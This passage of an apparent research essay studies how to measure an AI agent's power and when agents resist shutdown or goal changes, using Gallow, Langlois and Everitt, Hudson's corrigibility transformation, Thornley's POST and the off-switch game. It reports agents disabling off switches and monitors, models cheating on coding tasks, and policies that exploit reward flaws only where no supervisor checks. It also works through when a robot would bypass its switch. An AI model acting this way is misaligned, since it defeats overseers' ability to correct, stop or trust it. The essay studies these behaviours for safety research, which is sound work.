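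The third bias is towards preserving desires. In Gallow's example, an agent will choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, but it can first adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. If agents care only about the outcome, half of all random agents already prefer *a* and are indifferent to the change, and the other half refuse it. If agents may also care about whether their desires change, there are three possible futures: *a* with new desires, *a* with the original desires, and *b* with the original desires. An agent then changes its desires only if it prefers the first future to both of the others. Gallow concludes only that the probability of keeping the original desires is above 50%. If the
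values of the three futures have identical distributions, the probability is exactly 2/3, because the future with new desires is the best of the three one time in three.

For the hub, with *a* and *b* as the two jobs, the argument gives these chances that a random robot keeps its goal. The calculation assumes normally distributed desires and counts an indifferent robot as half a robot that keeps its goal.

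| What happens after the change | Robot cares only about the job | Robot may also care about the change itself |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does job A | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| The robot does either job, with equal probability | 1 | 0.70 |
| The robot does job A, and could do nothing else if unchanged | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the robot has only one job open to it either way, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal, which has no choices left to guide. This shows that the bias arises because preserving desires is a way of keeping options open, and Gallow himself attributes both biases to the same mechanism. The middle row also includes his bias against chance, since the unpredictable new goal is the best plan 30% of the time, compared with 33% for the predictable one.

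Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but doesn't think it holds in every decision. He describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button changes its goal to pressing the right one, and pressing the right button restores the original goal, so the agent can't pursue its original goal without losing it for a while. The bias also doesn't make resistance near certain. Gallow proves that in a grand-world decision among n complete plans, each plan has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best. There are three plans at the hub: keep the goal and do job A, keep it and do job B, or accept the change. At least a quarter of random robots therefore accept the change.

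### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute that having a goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it still has. In one of their examples, as a critic retells it, Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, so she paints on the first day and stops on the second, when the blue wall is no longer her goal.

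The natural reply, which Southan and his co-authors call the delay objection, is that Marian acts irrationally when she decides not to press the button, since she still wants the wall to be blue. They answer that rationality doesn't forbid her to set herself up to fail at a goal she won't have when she fails. In the forum discussion *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, the critic responds that it is irrational not to take the necessary means to one's goal, whether or not one still has the goal when the failure happens. Keeping the goal is a necessary means, and Marian knows this when she decides.

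The critic is right about the agents in Gallow's and Tarsney's models, which by definition choose whatever has the highest expected utility by their present desires. A robot that values job A at 1 and job B at 0.4 expects a value of 1 if it keeps its goal and 0.7 if it accepts a random new one, so it keeps its goal. The timing argument leaves this calculation unchanged, but it challenges the models' assumption that having a goal commits an agent to judging the whole future by that goal.

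Another participant in the discussion distinguishes an agent that scores every future moment by its present goal (the original-goal reading) from one that scores each moment by the goal it will have then (the successor reading). But an agent that used the successor reading to make decisions wouldn't be indifferent to updates. A robot that wants to save electricity gets 0.4 per step from its better job, so it would welcome a random new goal with an expected score of 2/3. It would do even better with a goal that gives the maximum reward to every state. The participant predicts that such agents would rush to adopt goals that are very easy to achieve.

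Southan rejects this description of the view. He replies that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything; it only has to leave nothing dissatisfied. If an agent counts only failures of goals it still has when they fail, keeping the goal and losing it both score zero, and instrumental rationality permits either. He also grants that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely, and says that the argument doesn't predict what an agent will do. The argument shows that a prediction of resistance needs a premise about how the agent evaluates futures in which its goal is different, but it gives no reason to expect agents to accept modification and no third way of scoring them.

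### When someone overrides the agent's actions

Real learning systems differ in how they account for interference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study overrides with a modified-action MDP. This adds one rule to an ordinary MDP, which gives the probability of each executed action in a state, given the agent's policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws their diagram to show that the agent chooses based on the state alone, without seeing whether an override will follow.

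Suppose a robot's goal assigns 1 per step to job A, 0.4 to job B and 0.6 to a third job. The robot can take the third job or go to the hub, where an overseer sends nearly every robot to job B, whatever it chose. The robot's learning algorithm determines whether it learns to go to the hub or take the third job.

- Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will afterwards carry out the best available actions. Langlois and Everitt prove that it settles on the policy that would be best without overrides. The robot keeps going to the hub and ends up at job B.
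- Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most. Overrides affect these earnings, so the robot learns to take the third job.
- Sarsa, another standard algorithm, estimates an action's value from the next action in the sequence. If the programmer uses the action the policy selected, the algorithm ignores overrides, like Q-learning. If the programmer uses the executed action, it takes future overrides into account but not one that affects the present choice.

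A Q-learner's estimates for the hub would average 2/3 over random goals, but a robot that always ends up at job B has a POWER of 1/2. An agent's own estimate of its prospects therefore can't replace a measure of its power.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on two small grid tasks. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could collect a small reward by drinking whisky, which made many of its later movements random. Q-learning and the version of Sarsa that ignores overrides left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Evolution strategies and the other version of Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both tasks, because each treated the supervisor's interruptions and the whisky's effects in the same way.

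The designers could fix this by modelling drunkenness as part of the environment's transitions and the interruption as an override. A Q-learning agent would then learn to avoid the whisky and still ignore the supervisor. They can make this change only if an override depends only on the state and the action the policy selects there.

In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, the agent chose between a simulated task and a real one. In either task, it could earn an extra point by exploiting a flaw in the rewards. Before letting it act in the real task, a supervisor checked what its policy would do in the simulated one, and aborted the run if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Q-learning chose the real task, tried to exploit the flaw and was caught, for a penalty of 3 points. Evolution strategies found a policy that exploited the flaw in the real task but not in the simulated one, for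 3 points. This happened in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the lower-scoring Q-learner is arguably the better agent to have, because it makes the flaw in the rewards obvious.

An ordinary MDP with these states can't represent this overseer in its transition probabilities, because the result of an action in the real task depends on what the policy would do elsewhere. An analyst measuring the agent's power therefore has to compare whole policies rather than look for the best action in each state.

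### Crediting the returns after an update

An agent can be indifferent to overrides because of how its algorithm estimates value. Hudson proposes a corrigibility transformation, which produces a similar indifference to goal updates by changing the reward instead. It turns an existing goal into one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels.

The robot that values job A at 1 and job B at 0.4 shows the problem. If the overseer asks it to accept a random new goal at the hub, accepting is worth 0.7 per step by its present goal and refusing is worth 1. If the designers remove the option to refuse, but the robot can disable the update channel at a loss of 0.05, it will do so because 0.95 is more than 0.7. If they instead give it a large reward for each update, it has a reason to provoke updates that nobody meant to send.

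Hudson's transformation lets the robot refuse updates freely, but rewards it for accepting them as if it had refused. The new reward for an action is the expected return, under the original goal, of taking that action and refusing any update. Choosing to accept updates adds a small constant bonus, δ, whether or not a request arrives. The robot receives the whole reward when it selects the action, and its discount rate is set to 0, so later rewards don't affect its choice. It still plans ahead in effect, because the reward is itself a forecast of long-term returns.

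| Robot's choice | Return by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the new goal | 0.7 | 1 + δ |
| Refuse it | 1 | 1 |
| Disable the channel and refuse | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Accepting is now the best choice, even though the update has the same effects as before. The robot still becomes equally likely to do either job, and the old goal still loses 0.3 per step. The only change is in what the agent is credited with. The loss gives the agent a reason to resist if it is credited with what its successor earns for the old goal. Crediting it instead with what it would have earned by refusing removes the loss from its calculation.

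Each way of scoring gives a different average for an upgrade that adds a third job and replaces the goal. The average is 1/2 on the original-goal reading, 3/4 on the successor reading, and 2/3 if the agent is credited as though it had refused. The 2/3 describes an incentive, not what anyone can achieve after the update. For agents whose original goals would welcome such an upgrade, Hudson suggests crediting whichever answer is better by the original goal, so that the upgrade doesn't distort their other choices.

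Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal pursues the original goal as well as it did before the transformation until the first update request arrives, provided the environment doesn't respond differently to agents merely because of their goals. The result covers goals that place no value on which goal the agent has. For example, an agent that wanted above all to remain a chess player would still lose something the transformation doesn't replace.

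Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models were told that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. This fell to 1% when the prompt gave the transformed version of their goal, although they still cheated in about 92% of cases. Because the prompt explained the scoring rule, the experiment shows that the models can follow such a rule but doesn't show that training would instil it. Hudson did train agents on the transformed reward in small grid environments, where they usually accepted shutdown requests from the designated channel without taking extra steps to prevent or provoke them.

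## Which options should count: active capacities and passive susceptibilities

All the measures start from a list of what the agent can do, which is hard to write because "can" is ambiguous. "The robot can switch itself off" and "the robot can be switched off" both imply that the robot might end up off. The first describes an active capacity, an ability to bring about a change by one's own choice. The second describes a passive susceptibility, a liability to be changed by something or someone else. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since antiquity. Economists who study freedom of choice have argued about the related question of whether an option adds anything if nobody would want to take it.

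### Powers to act and powers to be acted on

In Book 9 of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle defines power in the primary sense as a source of change in another thing, or in the thing itself considered as another. The last clause covers cases like his Book 5 example of a doctor who treats himself, healing as a doctor and recovering as a patient. A robot that switches itself off fits this pattern, because its program changes the state of its power supply.

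Aristotle recognises two further kinds of power. One is the power of being acted on, which oily things have because they can burn. The other is a state that protects a thing from destruction and from change for the worse. In this wide sense, "can switch itself off", "can be switched off" and "cannot be switched off" all describe powers. A measure can't use the wide sense, because a robot would then have one power if others can switch it off and a different power if they can't. In Book 5, Aristotle wavers on whether being perishable is a power. He writes that things break "not by having a potency but by not having one", but adds that people call a perishable thing capable of perishing, since otherwise it would not have perished. He ends by defining the other senses in terms of the active one.

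Locke, in *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, distinguishes active from passive power. Fire has an active power to melt gold, and gold has a passive power to be melted. He calls active power the more proper meaning of "power". When a cue strikes a billiard ball, the ball's motion is "bare passion", and if the ball then hits another, it only passes on the motion it received. By this standard, a robot that shuts down because a command arrives shows no active power, even though its own program carries out the shutdown. Leibniz, in *New Essays*, his reply to Locke, adds that a single change is an action in one subject and a passion in another, so it involves two powers. When an overseer presses the switch, the overseer's active power and the robot's passive power produce one event, and a measure that counted both powers would count that event twice.

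Locke also says that to be free with respect to an action, a person must be able to do it or not do it, whichever they prefer. He imagines a man who is carried, fast asleep, into a room with someone he has longed to see, and then locked in. The man wakes and gladly stays. His staying is voluntary, but he is not at liberty, because he couldn't leave. A robot that wants to save electricity is in the same position if its overseer is about to switch it off, because it will get what it wants but has no choice about being switched off.

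The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld worked out how the two sides fit together in law. A person has a legal power if their choice can change a legal relation, and the other party then has a matching liability. The opposite of a liability is an immunity, which a person has when the other party lacks that power. Hohfeld called this lack a disability. Suppose A mails B an offer to sell a piece of land for $10,000 when it is worth $15,000. B can now create a contract by mailing an acceptance, so B has a power and A has a liability. Hohfeld valued B's position at about $5,000. A can end B's power by withdrawing the offer in time, unless A has granted B a binding option.

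Hohfeld's scheme applies to the robot by analogy. An overseer with a working switch has a power, and the robot has the corresponding liability, which is what exposure means here. A robot that cannot be switched off has an immunity, but an immunity always holds against someone in particular. A landowner has an immunity against a stranger selling his land, but not against a sheriff selling it under a court order. Likewise, a robot may be immune from being switched off by the night staff but not by its manufacturer. Hohfeld also distinguishes having a power from being free to use it. A landowner who has promised not to sell still has the power to sell, although doing so would break the promise. So a rule that forbids the staff to press a working switch does not give the robot an immunity.

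| The robot … | Aristotle | Locke | Hohfeld, by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| can switch itself off | Power to act | Active power | Power |
| can be switched off | Power to be acted on | Passive power | Liability, with a power in the overseer |
| cannot be switched off | Power to resist change | No passive power in this respect | Immunity, with a disability in everyone else |

The political theorist Peter Morriss, who analysed power as an ability to bring about outcomes, also distinguished ability from what he called ableness. Someone has an ability if they would succeed under suitable conditions, and ableness if they can succeed under their actual conditions. A robot with a working shutdown routine and a jammed relay has the ability to switch itself off but not the ableness. The transition probabilities of an MDP describe actual conditions, so POWER and empowerment measure something closer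 to ableness. Measuring what the robot could do after someone frees the relay requires a second model.

### Why plausible axioms lead to counting

Even if an analyst knows which options are the agent's own, it isn't obvious how much one more adds. Economists treat this as a problem of ranking opportunity sets, which are sets of options from which a person can have any one simply by choosing it. Pattanaik and Xu, in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (1990), proposed three axioms for deciding which of two finite sets offers more freedom:

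- No choice: any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- Expansion: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

Each axiom looks mild, but only one transitive ranking satisfies all three: the set with more options offers more freedom, and sets of equal size offer the same amount. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik give the proof in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, and the running example illustrates it. By the no-choice axiom, {job B} and {off} are equal, so by independence, adding job A to both makes {job A, job B} equal to {job A, off}. By expansion, {job B, off} ranks above {job B}, so by independence, {job A, job B, off} ranks above {job A, job B}. Repeating such steps compares sets of any finite size.

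On this ranking, an off option that the agent controls always adds freedom, exactly as much as a third job would. Replacing job B with off leaves the agent's freedom unchanged. Risk doesn't affect the ranking either if the analyst treats each available lottery as an option. A robot at the hub with a chance switch can still head for job A or job B, so it has two options, as it would without a switch. The number of options falls to one only when the switch is certain to fire and both choices lead to off.

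The philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed an index that divides the number of actions a person is free to take by the number on a given list. If the list contains the two jobs and off, the hub without a switch scores 2/3 and the hub with the agent's own switch scores 1. If the list leaves out off, the hub without a switch also scores 1. The choice of list therefore determines whether a robot that can't switch itself off counts as lacking any freedom.

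A set of options also doesn't show why an option is missing. The survey compares two people who can't become footballers, one because the state bars black players and one because of a physical handicap, and notes that someone could see the state's ban as the greater loss of freedom. Similarly, a broken arm and an overseer's veto both remove job B from the robot's set, but only the veto is an exercise of someone else's power over the robot.

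### Options that nobody would want

Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom with an example about going home from the office. He compared being allowed only to hop home on one leg with being allowed only to walk. Each case offers one option, but he found it absurd to say that the first gives him as much effective freedom as the second. By the same reasoning, someone who can already walk gains no real freedom from permission to hop. Sen concluded that effective freedom depends on preferences.

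On Sen's view, being able to switch itself off adds freedom to a robot that wants to save electricity, but none to a robot with an identical body whose goal gives 1 to job A and 0 to off, because only the first has a reason to do it. This is a reasonable account of what the switch is worth to each robot, but it depends on the agent's goal, which the formal measures leave out.

The economists Jones and Sugden avoid this by using the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the agent's position. They call an option significant if at least one of these preferences ranks it strictly above everything else in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one makes no difference.

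They also proved that these two principles contradict the no-choice axiom whenever every reasonable preference ranks some option above another. Suppose every plausible goal for a warehouse robot ranks job A above off. Adding job A to {off} adds a significant option, so {job A, off} offers more freedom than {off}. Adding off to {job A} adds an insignificant one, so {job A, off} offers the same freedom as {job A}. So {job A} offers more freedom than {off}, but the no-choice axiom makes them equal.

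At least one of the three principles must be dropped. Sugden argued that the principle about significant options doesn't fit the view that choosing matters because it exercises a person's judgement. Adding an obviously better fourth option to three closely matched ones leaves the person with less to think about. But there is no reason for a measure of power to reward hard thinking, so here it is better to drop the no-choice axiom. A robot that can only do job A then has more power than a robot that is off, as long as every plausible goal ranks job A above being off. Permuted inclusion and POWER with uniform rewards assign these two robots equal power because they treat all outcomes alike.

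David Kreps (1979) gave a different reason to value options: people often don't know what they will want later. In his theory, the value of a set of options is the sum, over all the tastes a person might turn out to have, of the best option's value according to each taste. POWER has much the same form, with goals in place of tastes, but Kreps's chooser is unsure of their own future preferences, whereas with POWER only the observer is unsure of the agent's goal.

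An added off switch is then worth something if the agent might later want to use it. Suppose a robot on its way to the hub favours job A, but has a 10% chance of changing its goal to saving electricity before it arrives. With that goal, it could get 0.4 per step from job B or 0.9 from being off. Having its own switch is therefore worth an expected 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.05 per step.

This calculation uses the successor reading. On the original-goal reading, the same switch lowers the robot's expected value. If the robot's goal changes, it will use the switch to go to off, which is worth 0 by the original goal. Without the switch, it would have gone to job B, worth 0.4. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A robot that judges its future by its present goal would therefore prefer not to have a switch that only it could press.

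### Four rules for counting futures

An analyst who has to decide whether off belongs among the agent's options could use one of these rules:

- Reachability: count every final state in which the agent might end up.
- Control: count an outcome only if the agent can both bring it about and refrain from it. To grade this, take the highest probability the agent can give the outcome, subtract the lowest, and add up the results.
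- Plausible goals: count only the options that some plausible goal would choose.
- Same lifespan: compare only futures in which the agent runs for equally long.

The table shows them applied to the hub. The plausible goals are all about moving boxes, so each ranks both jobs above off. The last column counts the futures in which the agent keeps running.

| Switch at the hub | Reachability | Control | Plausible goals | Same lifespan |
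|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The agent's own | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fires with probability 0.3 | 3 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 |
| An overseer's, which the agent can provoke or avoid | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Reachability measures what could happen to a thing, so it counts passive susceptibilities as if they were active capacities. A parcel on a conveyor belt might end up at any of fifty addresses, so by this measure it has more power than the robot that sorts it.

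The control rule has the best philosophical support. It matches Locke's account of liberty and Aristotle's remark that heat can only heat, whereas medical knowledge can produce both health and disease. With the chance switch, the robot can vary the probability of each job between 0 and 0.7, but the probability of off is 0.3 whatever the robot does. Off therefore adds nothing to the score, which falls from 2 to 1.4.

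Cases are harder when someone else completes what the agent starts. Suppose the robot's arm is broken, and an engineer repairs it if and only if the robot presses a call button. A rule that excluded everything others do to the agent would leave out the repair and understate what the robot can do, because pressing the button leads to job B almost as directly as having a working arm. The control rule counts the repair because it depends on the robot's choice.

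But the overseer who switches the robot off whenever it blocks the fire exit fits the same description, since in both cases the robot does something and a person responds by changing the robot. Any rule that counts the requested repair because it depends on the robot's choice must also count the provoked shutdown. Hohfeld's treatment of inns gives some support for crediting the robot with an option that consists of making someone else use their power over it. An innkeeper has to take in travellers who apply properly and offer enough money, so Hohfeld describes the traveller as holding a power, even though the innkeeper provides the room. The innkeeper can end this power by going out of business.

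The robot's hold over the engineer and the overseer is revocable in the same way. An analyst can show this by giving two scores for the hub in the last row of the table, 3 while the overseer follows the policy and 2 if the overseer stops reacting to the blocked exit. If the robot had its own switch, the score would be 3 in both cases.

### When plausibility decides what counts

The plausible-goals rule gives Sen's answer about shutdown even if we don't know the agent's goal. Its weakness is that it discounts options that are dangerous because they are strange. Suppose a robot can open a valve and flood the warehouse. No goal its designers consider plausible would lead it to do this, so the rule doesn't count the option toward the robot's power. Yet much of the worry about powerful AI systems concerns goals that nobody meant to give them. An option can also matter even if the robot never uses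 it, for instance if the robot can threaten to open the valve.

The rule also has a formal problem. In *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, Puppe and Xu study a method that compares two sets by pooling them and counting how many members of each are essential in the combined set. On one reading, an option is essential if at least one of a given list of preferences ranks it best. They show that this method can produce cyclic rankings.

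In a version of their example, one robot can dust any one of three shelves, another can carry either parcels or letters, and a third can only dust the whole room. The plausible goals differ in every way except that they all rank dusting the whole room above dusting a single shelf.

- The shelf duster beats the carrier by 3 to 2, because each of the five tasks is best for some goal.
- The carrier beats the room duster by 2 to 1.
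- The room duster beats the shelf duster by 1 to 0, because no goal ranks a single shelf best once the whole room is available.

Counting within each set separately removes the circle. The scores are then 3, 2 and 1, which ranks the shelf duster above the room duster even though the room duster's one option is better under every plausible goal. Averaging the best value over goals, as Kreps and POWER do, avoids both the circle and this ranking, but the analyst then has to specify how likely each goal is as well as which goals are plausible.

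### Refusing to compare different lifespans

The same-lifespan rule comes from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for training agents that don't resist shutdown. He calls a sequence of states and actions a trajectory, and its length is the number of steps before the agent is shut down. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A POST-agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two options chooses between them at random.

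Lacking a preference between two trajectories differs from valuing them equally. If an agent assigned a utility to every trajectory, it would be neutral between a short one and a long one only when their utilities were exactly equal, and any small improvement to either would give it a preference. Thornley compares the POST-agent to someone choosing ice cream, who might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the mint with chips over the plain mint. No set of utilities can represent this pattern, because pistachio would need the same utility as two flavours whose utilities differ. Thornley admits that he would choose the pistachio if the mint had raisins in it, whereas a POST-agent's lack of preference would persist however much either trajectory improved or worsened.

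Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, leads an agent to ignore the probabilities of different lifespans when it maximises expected utility. The agent acts roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. Suppose a robot values job A at 1 and being off at 0, and faces a 30% chance of shutdown at the hub. It can disable the switch by taking one extra step, which lowers its utility by 0.05. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser disables the switch, because its expected utility is 0.95 if it does and 0.7 if it doesn't. A POST-agent of this kind considers only the utility it would get if it kept running, which is 0.95 with the switch disabled and 1 otherwise, so it leaves the switch alone.

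Thornley's proposal is about what agents should prefer, not how to measure their power. A counting rule based on it would score each lifespan separately and never add or compare the scores. The table shows only the score for futures in which the robot keeps running. That score is 2 however the switch works.

A measure that uses this rule can't count shutdown as a loss of power, because a robot with a 99% risk of shutdown gets the same score for the futures in which it keeps running as a robot with no risk. The rule also treats repairs strangely. It counts a repaired arm in full, because the arm lets the robot do more within the same lifespan, but it doesn't count a new battery that extends the robot's working life from five years to ten.

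The rule also treats shutdown and modification differently. If an overseer replaces the robot's goal, the robot may keep running for just as long, so the two futures are still comparable under the rule, and the change counts as a loss on the original-goal reading. A POST-agent might therefore allow its overseer to switch it off but still resist retraining.

### Steering and luck

An agent can also score highly because its prospects happen to be good, even if it has little influence over them. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) asks how much power people lose as they come to rely on an AI system that can only give advice. For example, a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions may follow them turn by turn a year later, and no longer be able to work out the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and nothing forced the driver to obey.

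Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting. It must not depend on a distribution over goals. It must track steering (the ability to change outcomes) rather than luck (how valuable the reachable outcomes already are). It must be zero for an adviser whose messages have no effect, and equal a direct agent's power if the person being advised always complies. Finally, it must let us calculate the size of a loss of power by subtraction.

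Oberman holds that POWER fails the first two conditions, and the example shows how it can fail on steering. Suppose most goals assign job A a high reward, so that its reward is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. A robot permanently stuck at job A has a POWER of 0.75, which is more than the 2/3 of a robot at the hub that can choose between two ordinary jobs. POWER leaves out the current state's reward, but that doesn't change the result, because the stuck robot gets the same reward at every later step.

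One possible fix is to subtract what the robot would get on average if it chose its actions at random. The robot stuck at job A and a robot that is off then both score 0. With uniform rewards, the hub scores 1/6 without a switch, 1/4 with the agent's own switch and 0.117 with a 30% chance switch. The control rule ranks these three cases in the same order.

However, a version of Sen's objection still applies. Suppose off has a reward of 0 under every goal, so no robot would ever choose it. Giving the robot its own switch leaves its best average reward at 2/3 but lowers the reward from choosing at random from 1/2 to 1/3. Adding a useless option therefore doubles the score from 1/6 to 1/3. Subtracting the reward of a fixed default, such as always going to job A, instead of the reward from choosing at random prevents this, because adding actions doesn't change the default.

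Oberman uses a default of this kind to measure the adviser's power, defined as the greatest distance by which the adviser can move events away from what the person would have done alone. This counts destructive capacity in full. A robot that could flood the warehouse would score highly by a similar measure, whatever goals its designers thought plausible. But the measure depends on how far an agent can move events, not how many directions it can choose from, so a robot that can already replace the default outcome with a completely different one scores no higher if it can also do a third job.

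### Power that depends on someone else's goodwill

Oberman measures the power of the person receiving advice by what that person can guarantee. For each goal, the measure takes the highest value the person can secure whatever messages the adviser sends. One position gives at least as much power as another if it secures at least as much value for every goal. Oberman links this to the republican view of freedom, defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, which holds that people subject to someone else's arbitrary will are not free, even if that person never interferes.

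Measures based on guarantees can distinguish a robot that nobody can switch off from one whose overseer could switch it off at any time but never wants to. In Hohfeld's terms, only the first robot has an immunity. The probability of shutdown is 0 in both models, so POWER, empowerment and the control rule give the two robots the same score.

With an overseer who is free to press the switch or not, the robot can guarantee only the smaller of two rewards, that of its better job and that of being off. A robot whose goal gives 1 to job A and 0 to off can guarantee 0. A robot that wants to save electricity can guarantee only 0.4, because the overseer might leave it running. Oberman keeps the values for different goals separate, but averaging them over independent uniform rewards makes them comparable with POWER. The chance that both of the robot's possible rewards exceed t is (1 − t²)(1 − t), so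 the average guarantee is

∫₀¹ (1 − t²)(1 − t) dt = 5/12, or about 0.42

| Robot's situation | Average guaranteed reward |
|---|---|
| Hub, no switch | 2/3 |
| Hub, only the agent has a switch | 3/4 |
| Hub, only the overseer has a switch | 5/12 |
| Hub, both have one | 1/2 |
| Off | 1/2 |

The robot's own switch is still worth 1/12 when the overseer has one too, because it protects the robot from being kept running against its goal.

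The last row is harder to accept. A robot that is off scores higher than a running robot whose overseer could switch it off. The robot that is off does at least as well for every goal, not only on average, because the exposed robot's guaranteed reward is never more than the reward of being off. By this measure, a robot that has worked undisturbed for ten years would lose no power if its overseer switched it off.

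Counting only what an agent can guarantee also leaves out what it can get with others' help. The engineer might refuse to come, so the requested repair adds nothing to what the robot can secure. The provoked shutdown adds nothing either, since the overseer might ignore the blocked exit. Oberman's own model has a similar gap. It assumes that when people don't follow the assistant's advice, they don't use the information in it either. A driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and then pick a third route. The model doesn't count this benefit from the assistant.

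Oberman calls using the worst case a normative commitment. An analyst can adopt a weaker one by taking the worst case only over what other people might realistically do. If a service contract makes the engineer's visits reliable, the repair counts. If a sensor cuts the power whenever something blocks the fire exit, the provoked shutdown counts too, and the robot can in effect switch itself off by blocking the exit. The score then depends on which choices the model leaves open to the engineer and the overseer, so the analyst has to state those choices along with the score.

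## When being open to shutdown helps an agent

Under a measure that counts only active capacities, exposure to others' actions can lower an agent's power but never raise it. An example from the economist Thomas Schelling suggests that this is a mistake. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, although nobody wants to be sued. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, calls this right "the power to make a promise". It looks like a liability once a lawsuit begins, but if nobody could sue a corporation, few people would lend it money or sign contracts with it, because they would have no remedy if it broke its word.

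Promises that nobody can enforce are often worthless. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both would be better off if the prisoner could bind himself to keep quiet, but they may find no way for him to do so.

### Access in exchange for a switch

A warehouse owner could treat a robot the way a lender treats a corporation. Suppose the owner lets any robot do jobs A and B, but lets a robot drive a forklift among the staff only if an overseer can switch it off. At the hub, the switch turns the robot off with probability 0.3, whatever the robot does. The last column gives the average reward the robot can guarantee if the overseer may press the switch at any time.

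| Robot at the hub | POWER | Empowerment | Average guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs, no switch | 0.667 | 1 bit | 0.667 |
| Two jobs, overseer's switch | 0.617 | 0.70 bits | 0.417 |
| Three jobs, overseer's switch | 0.675 | 1.11 bits | 0.45 |
| Three jobs, no switch | 0.75 | 1.58 bits | 0.75 |

The robot has slightly more POWER and empowerment with the switch and the forklift than with neither. For any firing probability q, its POWER with three jobs is 3/4 − q/4, so having both raises its POWER if q is below 1/3. Having both raises its empowerment if q is below about 0.37.

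The last row separates the effect of the switch from the effect of the job it makes possible. The third job adds 0.083 to the robot's POWER, and the switch takes away 0.075. The robot would have more power if the owner let it drive the forklift without a switch. It has to be open to shutdown to get the new capacity, just as a borrower has to be open to lawsuits to get a loan.

The exposed robot's average guarantee, however, stays below 1/2 no matter how many jobs the owner adds, because the overseer might always switch it off. A measure based on guarantees can therefore show a benefit from this bargain only if the analyst assumes some limit on when the overseer will press the switch.

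If the robot can choose whether to accept the switch, that choice is an active capacity. It gives the robot every lottery it could obtain by accepting or by refusing, so inclusion ranks having the choice above being forced to do either. Suppose a robot's goal assigns a value of 1 to the forklift job, 0.6 to job A, 0.2 to job B and 0 to being off. This robot will accept the switch if the risk of shutdown is below 40%. A robot that likes job A best will refuse it.

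The bargain works only if the robot can't back out of it. If the robot could disable the switch after getting the forklift, it would have an incentive to do so, and an owner who knew this would not hand the forklift over. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling looked back on his book in 1993 and repeated its claim that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". The ability to disable the switch adds to the robot's power if an analyst assumes that the owner's behaviour is fixed, but it may prevent the robot from getting a job if the model includes the owner's response.

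But being able to bind oneself can also be a disadvantage. Schelling notes that a secret ballot is a nuisance to a voter who wants to sell their vote, since they can't prove how they voted, but it protects a voter who fears coercion. Similarly, a thief who steals the robot's control panel can threaten to switch the robot off unless it opens the warehouse door, and the robot gains nothing from being exposed to this threat.

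### The off-switch game

Being open to shutdown can also help an agent if the overseer knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can carry out its plan at once, bypassing its off switch; it can switch itself off; or it can defer, announcing the plan and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

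Suppose the plan is worth either +4 or −2 to the person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which.

- If the robot acts at once, the expected value is (4 − 2)/2 = 1.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers, the person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is (4 + 0)/2 = 2.

The robot therefore does best by leaving its switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly, and is strictly better if the robot also thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

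Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected value of deferring becomes

½ · 4(1 − e) + ½ · (−2)e = 2 − 3e

Deferring is worth the same as acting at once when e = 1/3, so a robot whose overseer makes mistakes more often than that should bypass the switch. At e = 1/2 the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown unrelated to the plan's merits to a lightning strike, and show that exposure to such a shutdown never makes the robot better off. The chance switch in the running example causes this kind of shutdown.

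The error rate the robot should tolerate also falls quickly as it becomes more confident in its plan. If the plan is good with probability p ≥ 1/3, deferring is better than acting at once when the error rate e is below (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
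| 50% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.3% |
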